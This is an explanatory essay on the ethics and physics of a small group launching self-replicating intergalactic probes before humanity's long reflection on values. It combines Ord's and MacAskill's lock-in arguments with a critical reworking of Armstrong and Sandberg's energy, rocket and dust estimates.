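# Launching self-replicating space probes before humanity has decided what it values

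## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star or galaxy and builds copies of itself from the material it finds there. Nobody has built one, but scientists have discussed the idea since the 1970s because a few such machines could in principle settle an enormous region of space with no further effort from the people who sent them.

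Suppose that one day a single government, company or sect launches these probes while the rest of humanity is still arguing about what to do with the universe, or whether to do anything with it. The probes carry plans for what to build on arrival, and the plans reflect the group's own values, which might be a religion, a political creed, a theory of the good life, or simply a wish for as many descendants as possible. The launch might take little energy by the standards of a civilisation that could attempt it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would send probes to every galaxy within reach, though this is a theoretical estimate for machines that do not exist.

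How much the scenario matters depends on whether a group could launch such probes, whether anyone could undo the launch, whether the probes would keep the group's values, and how much would be lost. If the launch is impossible, the other questions don't matter. If others could recall or overtake the probes, humanity could still correct the mistake. If the probes' values drifted over generations of copying, the group would have thrown away everyone's choice, including its own. If humanity would have ended up wanting roughly what the group wanted, the loss would be small, though it would still be an insult that nobody else was asked.

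### The machine

The theory behind self-replicating probes came first, from work unrelated to space. In the 1940s and 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a machine as complex as itself. A machine that carries a full description of itself seems to need a description of the description, and so on without end. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) summarises von Neumann's solution. His machine exists on a grid of square cells, each in one of a fixed set of states. It is a box of 80 by 400 cells with a tail 150,000 cells long, and the tail holds coded instructions for building the box without a tail. The box first follows the instructions to build a second box out of the inert cells around it. Then it copies the tail, cell by cell, and attaches the copy to the new box. Any goals a builder wrote into a probe could pass to later generations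 in the same way, as text that each machine both follows and copies.

In a second model, von Neumann imagined a general-purpose constructor that can make any object, including itself, from a description and a stockroom of parts. A probe on an asteroid has no stockroom, so it must mine, refine and shape everything it needs, and most of the engineering difficulty is in those steps.

People often call self-replicating space probes "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, find no evidence that von Neumann ever connected his machines with interstellar travel. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed an interstellar probe in 1960 (Freitas and Merkle date the proposal to 1963). It would park in orbit near a promising planet, listen for artificial radio signals and repeat them back to the sender as a greeting, but it would not copy itself.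 The computer scientist Michael Arbib combined self-replication with interstellar travel in 1974, and he was already worried about the probes, asking, "What if they start to mutate?" The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous from 1981, when he argued that any advanced alien civilisation would have filled the galaxy with such probes by now, so their absence is evidence that no such civilisation exists.

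Freitas's 1980 paper was the first to work out the quantities. He started from Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's study of a fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, and added the fuel to stop and a factory to unload. The resulting probe would weigh more than ten million tons, nearly all of it fuel, and cruise at about 12 per cent of the speed of light. On arrival it would set down a 443-ton "seed" on a moon of a giant planet. The seed would grow into a factory, balloon-borne plants would collect helium-3 and deuterium from the planet's atmosphere, and after 500 years the complex would have produced one new probe. Freitas assumed manufacturing about ten times better than that of his day, and he meant the design to show that such a probe was plausible, not to serve as a blueprint. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of NASA's 1980 summer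 study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), includes a chapter on a self-replicating factory for the Moon.

*Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) concludes that self-replicating probes outperform nonreproducing Bracewell probes only when the search covers more than 1,000 stars and distances beyond 100 light years.

Armstrong and Sandberg round Freitas's seed up to 500 tons and use that as the upper limit for the mass of the replicator, the part of the probe that arrives and copies itself. Their own working figure is 30 grams. They base it on an analogy with living things (an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak) and concede that no one knows how to engineer the smallest molecular designs. The two figures differ by a factor of about 17 million, which shows how little anyone knows about the machine.

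### How far a probe could get

Copying has no natural stopping point. The expansion of the universe supplies one.

Distant galaxies recede from one another, and the farther apart they are, the faster they recede. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to marks on a stretching rubber band. Gravity holds smaller structures together, including the Milky Way and the other galaxies of our Local Group, but everything beyond the group is receding from us. Because large distances keep growing, cosmologists often use a grid that stretches with space, so that galaxies stay almost still on it. Distance on this grid, called *comoving distance*, is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor, which is the size of space relative to its size today.

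A ray of light crosses one light year of ordinary space every year. Because the grid underneath it keeps stretching, each year's stride covers a little less of the grid than the last. Writing $a(t)$ for the scale factor, a ray that sets out today will cover, over all future time, a comoving distance of

$$D = c\int_{\text{now}}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{a(t)}.$$

If this sum has no limit, a traveller with enough time could get anywhere. That would be true in a universe that contained only matter, where gravity would slow the expansion and $a$ would grow as $t^{2/3}$. Our universe appears to be accelerating towards exponential growth, which makes the terms shrink so fast that the sum is finite. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light years. A rough check gives nearly the same answer. He expects lengths eventually to double every 12 billion years, and pure exponential growth at that rate gives $12/\ln 2$,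 or about 17 billion light years.

Anything farther away than that is permanently out of reach, even though we can see a great deal of it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure picture of a tiny patch of sky, now lie beyond the boundary. Ord estimates that humanity could ever affect less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now visible, and the boundary is moving closer, currently by about one comoving light year per year.

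Probes are slower than light and fall short of its limit. Converted into light years, Armstrong and Sandberg's results look like this, with the caveat that no craft has come anywhere near such speeds:

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Farthest comoving distance | Bright galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 4 billion light years | about 116 million |
| 80% | about 7.6 billion light years | about 760 million |
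| 99% | about 13.3 billion light years | about 4.1 billion |

These galaxies make up the reachable universe. Its boundary depends on the standard cosmological model, which Ord warns is not settled science. If the expansion of the universe does not keep accelerating, the boundary may disappear, along with one reason for hurrying.

### Reflection before settlement

In the scenario, the rest of humanity is still deliberating about what it values. Some philosophers think it should do so for a very long time. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes a strategy in three phases, which *What is existential security* quotes. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster is low and stays low. It then undertakes what he calls the Long Reflection, and only then tries to achieve its potential.

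Formulalessness' *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog essay that argues with Ord's book passage by passage, quotes his guess that humanity would spend centuries or more on this reflection "before embarking on major irreversible changes to our future". The purpose is to find out which future would be best. If moral questions have true answers, humanity would look for those; if they do not, it would look for the answers people would converge on under ideal conditions. If people would not converge even then, Ord would settle for the best available compromise between the remaining views, and in a note he considers dividing the galaxies among them.

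William MacAskill was using the term "long reflection" before Ord's book appeared. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he points out that Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious man, thought slavery was justified, and argues that we probably hold views that will look as bad to our descendants. He therefore thinks humanity should keep its options open, lock in as little as possible and refrain from moving to the stars while perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years working out what is of value. For a species that may last billions of years, he says, this is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. In another interview he suggests a million years. He also thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that too would close off options.

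His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the point by comparing society to glass that is still hot and may at some point set, in a beautiful shape or a deformed one, a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*. The book favours going into space eventually, a position that Institute for the Future's *Book Review* summarises as yes, "but not right now". Both philosophers put reflection ahead of settlement because settlement copies the settlers' mistakes across distances that make them hard to undo, whereas a delay uses a small fraction of the time available.

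Ord writes "we" throughout, and Formulalessness raises the question of who that is. Ord compares the reflection with the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time had no part. If the people who like long arguments reflect among themselves and then act on the result, everyone else has much the same complaint against them as they would have against the group with the probes. A collective reflection therefore needs some way to hear from less reflective people and from cultures with quite different ideas of what counts as a reason. It also needs a way to reach decisions when disagreement persists, which makes it partly political.

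The long reflection also requires everyone to hold back in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this requirement is fatal to the idea. In the article that *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts, he argues that small local choices routinely add up, within decades, to changes too deep to reverse, so preventing them for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war does. His argument is strongest against a general freeze on irreversible change. Holding back only launches is a narrower demand, though a single defector is enough to defeat it. The boundary between Ord's phases is also less clear than it looks. EA Forum's *Long reflection* records the objection that reaching security may itself require large irreversible decisions, including space colonisation.

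### Lock-in, and what a launch would fix

The glass that sets is a metaphor for lock-in. Bayesian Investor's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book of the same name, accepted that arbitrary harms can last for decades but found the case for *permanent* lock-in unconvincing, because it seemed to rest on novel properties of AI that MacAskill had not spelled out. MacAskill has since spelled them out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought that also carefully discusses what lock-in means.

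The definition he rates best comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in their paper *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if two conditions hold:

1. Before that time there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
2. After it, the uncertainty is much smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

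*Global value lock-in* applies this to values. Before the event, powerful actors might end up with many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. This definition doesn't require anything to stay the same. If an event settled which of two rival countries would dominate the world, it would narrow what could happen even if the winner's system of government changed many times afterwards.

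MacAskill nevertheless prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, but in some of the cases that worry him most, rulers could change their minds and their society but never do. He also sees no sharp line at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant", so on his view lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed to happen had history gone differently, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes what we should expect the future to be worth.

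These definitions distinguish an act that is physically irreversible, because nobody can bring the object back, from one that fixes values, because it settles what the future will be for. MacAskill's never-repentant rulers fix values without doing anything physically irreversible, but a launch could be physically irreversible and still leave values open. His essay describes small spacecraft that would carry an AI system and robots to other galaxies, build up industry there and construct radio telescopes "in order to receive further instructions". Because signals travel faster than probes, a message sent a million years after the launch could still, as far as the cosmology goes, get to every galaxy that a probe at 99 per cent of light speed can reach. In principle, then, a civilisation could launch the probes first and decide what it values while they travel.

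If the probes obeyed only the group that built them, the future would be limited to what that group might come to want. This would leave more possibilities open than a fixed set of values, but considerably fewer than letting humanity as a whole decide. A group already certain of its values would have little reason to equip its probes to receive new instructions. Even probes with no built-in values would occupy territory. MacAskill thinks it plausible that star systems will be much easier to hold than to capture, a condition known as defence dominance. In that case, under a rule of "finders keepers", whoever arrived first could keep what they found indefinitely.

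## How one star's energy could send probes to every reachable galaxy

If whoever arrives first can keep a galaxy, it matters how hard galaxies are to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg set out to show that reaching them is surprisingly easy. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when our galaxy is so old and has so many stars, and they wanted to show that any aliens in millions of other galaxies would also have had time to get here. For that they needed only one method that known physics permits, even if it wasn't the best one and they couldn't predict when anyone could build it.

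"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that people will eventually be able to do on purpose anything that happens in nature, and that machines will eventually be able to do any task without supervision. Since acorns copy themselves and brains think, on these assumptions self-replicating machines, and AI to run them, should be possible within "the next few millennia". Every number that follows is a theoretical estimate for machines that do not exist.

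### The payload and the cost of stopping

Armstrong and Sandberg base their 30-gram replicator on an acorn, after considering smaller examples. A molecular assembler designed by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, which would build objects a few atoms at a time, would weigh about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. A bacterium weighs roughly a hundred times more, and the smallest seeds weigh about a millionth of a gram. Because an asteroid has no soil or rain, Armstrong and Sandberg allow thirty times the acorn's mass for solar collectors, something like legs or roots, and tools such as lasers. The instructions would add little mass, since DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram and three grams of it could hold all the data in the human world at the time of their estimate. The mass of the machinery needed to carry out the instructions is less certain.

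A launcher at home can speed the probe up, but nobody is waiting at the far end to slow it down, so the probe has to carry its own brakes. The simplest brake is a rocket that fires forwards, and it obeys the relativistic rocket equation:

$$\frac{\Delta v}{c}=\tanh\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed to lose, $m_0$ is the mass of the probe before it brakes, $m_1$ is the mass left afterwards (the replicator), and $I_{sp}/c$ is in effect the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light. Solving for the starting mass gives

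$$m_0=m_1\,\exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\Delta v/c)}{I_{sp}/c}\right).$$

The exhaust speed sits at the bottom of an exponent, so a slightly worse engine means an enormously heavier probe.

The exhaust speed is given by $I_{sp}/c=\sqrt{2\eta-\eta^2}$, where $\eta$ is the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy. Fission of uranium-235 converts about 0.09 per cent of its mass. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the engine achieves 90 per cent of this and that 5 per cent of the rocket is structure instead of fuel, which gives an exhaust speed of 0.0397 times the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, the exponent is 0.549 / 0.0397, or 13.8, and $e^{13.8}$ is about a million. A 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which they round up to 35.

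A fusion rocket, with an exhaust speed of 8.43 per cent of light speed, can stop from 80 per cent of light speed with a launch mass of about 14 tonnes, rounded up to 15. An antimatter rocket, with an exhaust speed of 56.7 per cent, can stop from 99 per cent with a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms, rounded up to 5. The engines are paired with different speeds because a fusion probe would have to weigh more than a billion tonnes to stop from 99 per cent, and a fission probe would have to weigh more than Jupiter.

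The paper doesn't discuss how much of the probes' fuel would decay during the trip. The fusion figure comes from burning deuterium with tritium, and tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so none would survive. Deuterium and helium-3 would work instead, since both are stable and release about as much energy per unit of mass. Decay is a bigger problem for the fission probe. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and a probe that leaves at half the speed of light needs more than two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. More than four fifths of its fuel would have decayed by then, and about 98 per cent of the galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg assign to fission probes are even farther away. An engine that bred its fuel from uranium-238, which has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, would lose far less. Without one, the fission probe works only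 for the nearest few per cent of its targets.

### A power station made out of Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg would power the probe launches with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of mirrors and collectors that orbit the Sun and capture its light. They propose building it from Mercury. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of about 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half the planet's mass, spread over that area, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. A reflecting film could be hundreds of times thinner, so Mercury has more than enough material.

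Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that mine rock and launch it into space, where other machines turn it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to the mine, so each batch helps build the next. They deliver a third of the energy in the sunlight that falls on them, and a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half the material is usable, and turning it into working collectors takes five years.

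On those figures, a square kilometre of collector can lift enough material in five years to build roughly 670 more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. The exact figures matter much less than the fact that collectors can be used to build more collectors, because with growth this fast, bad assumptions change the schedule relatively little. If each collector yielded only a tenth as much, the work would take a couple of decades longer.

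The hard part is building the first collectors. Smith (2021), in the undergraduate paper *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, points out that iron makes up only about 1 per cent of Mercury's crust, because nearly all the planet's iron is in the core. The first collectors would have to use silicon, magnesium and aluminium, a possibility that Armstrong and Sandberg also raise. Smith prefers to build around Mars, which is much easier to reach and has milder temperatures, and estimates that after about fifty years of construction the swarm's output would match the world's power consumption in 2019, roughly a twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output. Automation presumably explains much of the gap between this and Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of a complete swarm in 31 years. They assume that machines do everything from the start, whereas Smith has people and machinery arriving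 from Earth at each launch window, every 2.1 years.

A finished swarm would also be fragile. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out what happens when collectors on random orbits stop steering. One collision produces hundreds of fast fragments, each fragment can destroy another collector, and the process grinds the swarm to dust. An element's expected time to its first collision is about

$$t\approx\frac{\text{orbital period}}{2\pi F},$$

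where $F$ is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun this is about two months, and once the collisions start, the destruction takes days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about any complete swarm left to itself. At Mercury's distance, where an orbit takes 88 days, the formula gives two weeks.

That would destroy a monument meant to outlast its builders, but the launch needs only a few hours of the Sun's output, and the collectors would have power to steer. The launch also doesn't need a complete swarm. Pulling Mercury apart takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, more than the kinetic energy of the whole fusion fleet. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the sunlight would gather the energy for that fleet in about eight months, leave nearly all of Mercury in place, and go decades between collisions even without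 steering. With a swarm that small, a smaller group could also carry out the project.

### How the energy adds up

A fixed launcher accelerates the probe, so the probe carries fuel only for stopping and the rocket equation's fuel penalty applies only once. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a coilgun, a long line of magnetic coils that pull a projectile along, and assume that half the energy put in ends up in the probe. Lasers or particle beams could also accelerate the probe, without a barrel.

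The fission fleet shows how the sum works. A 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

$$(\gamma-1)\,mc^2=0.155\times 35{,}000\ \text{kg}\times c^2\approx 4.87\times10^{20}\ \text{J},$$

where $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. There are about 116 million bright galaxies in range, and each gets two probes, so the fleet has about 231 million probes and a total energy of 1.13 × 10²⁹ joules. The Sun produces 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm delivers a third of that and the launcher passes on half of what it receives, so one sixth of the Sun's output reaches the probes:

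$$\frac{1.13\times10^{29}\ \text{J}}{3.8\times10^{26}\ \text{W}\times\frac13\times\frac12}\approx 1{,}780\ \text{seconds},$$

or about half an hour.

The "six hours" in the paper's title come from the fusion fleet. Each fusion probe weighs less than half as much as a fission probe, but at 80 per cent of light speed it has nearly twice the kinetic energy (8.99 × 10²⁰ joules). Probes at that speed can reach 762 million galaxies. The whole fleet needs 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, which takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours, to collect.

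| Brake | Launch mass and speed | Galaxies | Probes per galaxy | Total energy | Sun's output, 30 g replicator | Sun's output, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t at 50% | 116 million | 2 | 1.13 × 10²⁹ J | 1,780 seconds | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 t at 80% | 762 million | 2 | 1.37 × 10³⁰ J | 21,600 seconds | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg at 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 5.27 × 10²⁹ J | 8,310 seconds | 4,390 years |
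| None | 1 kg at 99% | 4.13 billion | 40 | 9.05 × 10²⁸ J | 1,430 seconds | 754 years |

The last row uses the expansion of the universe as a brake. A coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, so it could arrive at a very distant one slowly enough to need almost no fuel. (The paper prints the kinetic energy of this probe ten times too high, but the total fits the correct value.)

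The six hours measure the energy required, not the time the launches would take. Launching the fusion fleet in six hours would be absurd, because it would mean firing 70,000 fifteen-tonne probes every second. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the launcher is the part of the design they describe least. Even a gun that accelerated probes at 100,000 times the Earth's gravity would have to be about 14 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to be more than 500 million kilometres long, over three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A lower launch efficiency would matter little, since it would only increase the six-hour figure in proportion. If no launcher of this kind can work, the only alternative in the calculation is the beams.

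### Dust

At 99 per cent of the speed of light a speck of dust is a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive and repair the damage from a hand grenade, about 800 kilojoules. At that speed, a grain carries as much energy as a grenade if it weighs about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² kilograms, which makes it about a hundredth of a millimetre across. To find how many probes a galaxy needs, they use

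$$R=\exp(dA\rho).$$

A probe with cross-section $A$ that travels a distance $d$ sweeps out a tube of volume $dA$. If space contains $\rho$ dangerous grains per unit volume, the expected number of fatal collisions is $dA\rho$, and the chance of having none is $e^{-dA\rho}$. $R$ is the inverse of that chance, the number of launches needed for one probe to arrive on average.

The calculation uses one square centimetre for $A$ and 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ grains per cubic centimetre for $\rho$. The paper's text gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light years), but this must be a misprint for gigaparsecs, which are a thousand times longer. The paper's table of distances gives 4.09 billion parsecs, and with megaparsecs almost every probe would get through. With the right unit, a probe would have an average of about 3.4 fatal collisions on the longest trip, so about one in 31 survives.

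Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 40 probes per galaxy "to guarantee that one arrives", but if each probe has a one in 31 chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of the 40 does is about 73 per cent. Slower probes are much more likely to arrive because their trips are shorter and only heavier grains, which are rarer, can destroy them. For these probes $R$ falls below two, so two per galaxy are enough.

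For the longest trips the formula is too pessimistic, because it assumes today's dust density all the way. As the universe expands, dust density falls as $1/a^3$, where $a$ is the scale factor, so the expected number of collisions is $A\rho c\int dt/a^3$. With the paper's cosmological figures, this is the number expected over about 5 billion light years at today's density, instead of 13.3 billion. If galaxies do not add much new dust in the meantime, about one probe in four would get through, and sending 40 per galaxy would be plenty.

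Armstrong and Sandberg take their dust density from *A Direct Upper Limit on the Density of Cosmological Dust*, by Petric, Telis and colleagues, who pointed the Chandra X-ray telescope at a very distant quasar. Dust along the way would scatter some of the X-rays and surround the quasar with a faint halo. They found no halo, and concluded that dust with grains of about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) makes up less than two millionths of the critical density, the average density at which space is flat. Armstrong and Sandberg treat this upper limit as the actual density, which is cautious because there may be less dust.

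But the limit on dust may be too low. Corrales and Paerels (2012), in *Cosmological X-ray Scattering from Intergalactic Dust*, found that the standard formula overestimates the scattering of low-energy X-rays, and that the same observation allows five times as much dust when those X-rays are excluded. That would multiply the exponent in the paper's formula by five, so the farthest galaxies would need about 27 million probes each. Allowing for the thinning of the dust reduces this to several hundred.

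None of these observations covers the grains most dangerous to a probe. The X-ray method in *Upper Limit on Dimming of Cosmological Sources by Intergalactic Grey Dust* (2009) works best for grains with radii of 0.2 to 2 microns, but a grain that can destroy a probe at 99 per cent of light speed has a radius of about 5 microns. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate the number of larger grains from the smaller ones, using a rule for dust inside galaxies in which the number of grains falls steeply with size. They think this overestimates the danger, because most models of interstellar dust have hardly any grains above a micron. They may be right, but nobody has checked this between galaxies. *X-ray Scattering Echoes and Ghost Halos from the Intergalactic Medium* (2015) concludes that reliably detecting even the smaller grains would require a telescope that spreads much less of a bright source's light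 across its image.

The probe's cross-section and the dust density enter the exponent in the same way, so a probe with ten times the cross-section faces the same collision risk as one flying through ten times the dust. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre is a needle 50 metres long. A 35-tonne uranium probe would be a rod 18 kilometres long. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the probe could pack itself tightly for the coasting phase and unfold to brake, but they probably didn't mean shapes this long and thin. For a pair of probes to be enough, a compact uranium block about 1.2 metres across would have to survive impacts a few thousand times as energetic as a grenade. That might be possible for a solid block of metal, but the paper makes a different assumption. They also mention a light shield that would fly ahead and ionise incoming grains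 so that a magnetic field on the probe could deflect them. They treat the shield as optional and leave it out of the calculation, but any probe thicker than a needle would probably depend on it.

Dust is far denser near home. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching straight from the Sun may not work, and propose staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way, which would add little time on a cosmic scale. A later study of flights to Alpha Centauri, *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016), supports this concern. It finds that heavy atoms in the interstellar gas would damage a quartz surface to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres, and that dust would melt and crater it. The gas between galaxies is much thinner and poorer in heavy atoms, but a probe travelling billions of light years would sweep up more than a hundred times as much gas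 as one flying to Alpha Centauri.

*Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) adds that nobody has accelerated a dust grain to such speeds and that no theory describes the impact, so the grenade comparison is also a guess.

### Where the estimate is weak

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of the design. They warn that with ten times as much large dust, getting out of the Local Group would become "problematic". But by their own formula, 40 probes per galaxy at 99 per cent of light speed would still be enough out to about 1.4 billion light years, far beyond the Local Group. That range includes only about one in 800 of the galaxies originally within reach.

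Rocket efficiency is the worse problem for fission. If the engine turned half as much of its fuel into energy, the exhaust speed would fall by a factor of $\sqrt2$, the exponent would rise from 13.8 to 19.6, and the probe would weigh about 300 times more, or nearly 10,000 tonnes. Such a drop is plausible, because the paper assumes that the engine reaches 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum but cites reactor designs that could reach a little over half.

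The launches would still need little energy, about six days of sunlight instead of half an hour. Uranium would run out first. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of it, and the heavier fleet would weigh about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the fissile uranium-235, so even the original fleet would use more than a third of Mercury's supply of that isotope. A breeder engine would help with this too.

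Other ways of stopping would avoid the exponential. Armstrong and Sandberg list magnetic sails, which push against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but leave them out to stay conservative. Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, proposes stopping the way some spacecraft already speed up, by swinging past a massive moving body. A probe would pass a black hole that orbits the giant one at the centre of the Milky Way, leave for the Andromeda galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, and brake with a similar encounter near Andromeda's centre. The strength of steel limits the speed, because the black hole's gravity stretches the craft. The craft would also have to pass within about a kilometre of its planned path, and Gould argues that it could navigate by observing how the black hole bends the light of background stars. This method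 needs no exotic fuel, but it is much slower than anything in the table.

The antimatter fleet's energy requirement is low because the calculation assumes that making antimatter takes the least energy physics allows. For each 5-kilogram probe, the fuel takes 4.49 × 10¹⁷ joules to make, which is 5 kilograms times $c^2$. If the antimatter factories wasted 99 per cent of their energy, the fleet would need about a day and a half of the Sun's output instead of two and a quarter hours. If they were only one part in a million efficient, it would need about 37 years. The antimatter would also have to be kept from touching ordinary matter for billions of years.

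The largest uncertainty is the mass of the replicator. Launch mass grows in proportion to payload, so replacing the 30-gram device with Freitas's 500-ton factory increases the time needed to collect the launch energy from hours to centuries or millennia (last column of the table). Armstrong and Sandberg rightly call these times insignificant on a cosmic scale, but a society that has to spend its star's entire output on one project for 11,400 years has plenty of time to change its mind. Fuel is also a limit, since a fleet with fission rockets and 500-ton replicators would need about 45,000 times as much uranium as they estimate Mercury holds.

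Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, describes the engineering closest to actual hardware, which is work on 3D-printing electric motors and electronics from materials found on asteroids and the Moon. Ellery argues that this leads to machines that can build copies of themselves. Ellery thinks molecular-scale replication is feasible but sets it aside, and starts from Freitas's 450-tonne factory, which modern methods could simplify. "Imminent" seems too strong, because nobody has yet assembled the parts into a machine that copies itself. If replicators do come from this work, the first ones will be much nearer to 500 tons than to 30 grams.

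### One long jump or many short ones

In most earlier models of galactic settlement, expansion proceeds in short hops between stars. In *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012), probes travel at 1 per cent of light speed to the 10 to 100 nearest stars and build colonies, and each colony sends out new probes to repeat the process. Ellery assumes that each probe makes two copies and calculates that 24 generations would fill the galaxy.

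Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose sending a probe directly to every galaxy, which they call high fan-out. A probe coasts through empty space without using energy, so reaching a distant galaxy takes more time than reaching a near one but no more energy. On arrival, the replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to every star in its new galaxy. The probes can then reach every star in two or three generations, which leaves far fewer chances for copying errors.

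Launching every probe directly from one star reduces how far they can go, because a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it, an effect the rocketless design uses. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) models probes that hop from galaxy to galaxy and leave each one at full speed, so the edge of the settled region moves at a constant speed. At half the speed of light, the hopping front would eventually cover about 8 billion light years, half the 16.5 billion that light could cover. A single coasting flight would cover 4 billion, so hopping would reach about eight times as many galaxies. At 99 per cent of light speed, hopping gains much less.

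Top speed therefore matters a great deal, and Olson and Ord offer an unusual argument that it may be low. It relies on the self-indication assumption, a contested principle about how to reason from one's own existence, according to which we should favour hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation. If fast expansion were possible, expanding civilisations would have filled much of space by now, leaving fewer young civilisations like ours in empty regions. On their model this divides the prior probability of each speed $v$ by $v^3$. Someone who initially thought top speeds of 10 per cent and 90 per cent of light speed equally likely would end up favouring 10 per cent by 729 to 1. A survey of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would undo part of the shift. People who reject the self-indication assumption have no reason to make the shift, and the engineering estimates don't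 depend on that assumption.

Hopping also reduces the energy needed at the start. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs a substantial fraction of a star's output because the home system supplies the energy to reach every galaxy. In Olson and Ord's model, the home system only has to launch the first spacecraft, and the galaxies it settles supply the energy for the rest. At the paper's launch efficiency, one 15-tonne fusion probe would take about three years of the world's energy consumption at the 2019 rate. One 5-kilogram antimatter probe would take about four days' worth, if making the antimatter took no more energy than the theoretical minimum.

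## Who could launch, and why they might

A group could settle the universe without asking anyone by launching one self-replicating probe, whose copies would then spread. How small the group could be depends mostly on how much energy one launch takes and who controls that energy.

### The price of one launch

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a launcher that is 50% efficient, so giving the 35-tonne fission probe its 4.87 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy would take about 9.7 × 10²⁰ joules. Like every figure for these machines, this is a theoretical estimate.

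The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. The International Energy Agency's figure is 655 exajoules, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). One launch would therefore take about as much energy as humanity uses in a year and a half. No government, let alone a sect, could set that much aside today.

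A complete Dyson swarm would deliver a third of the Sun's output, enough for one launch every 8 millionths of a second. The table shows how long different owners of energy would need to collect enough for one fission probe, with either the 30-gram replicator or the 500-ton upper limit.

| Energy available | Power | 30 g replicator | 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything humanity used in 2025 | 1.9 × 10¹³ W | 1.6 years | 27 million years |
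| One person's share of the swarm, split among ten billion people | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ W | 21 hours | 41,000 years |
| A billionth of the swarm | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ W | 2 hours | 4,100 years |
| A millionth of the swarm | 1.3 × 10²⁰ W | 8 seconds | 4 years |
| The whole swarm | 1.3 × 10²⁶ W | 8 millionths of a second | 2 minutes |

A group with a billionth of the swarm would have nearly 7,000 times as much power as all of humanity has now. A "small actor" here is therefore small only relative to a civilisation that already uses much of its star's energy.

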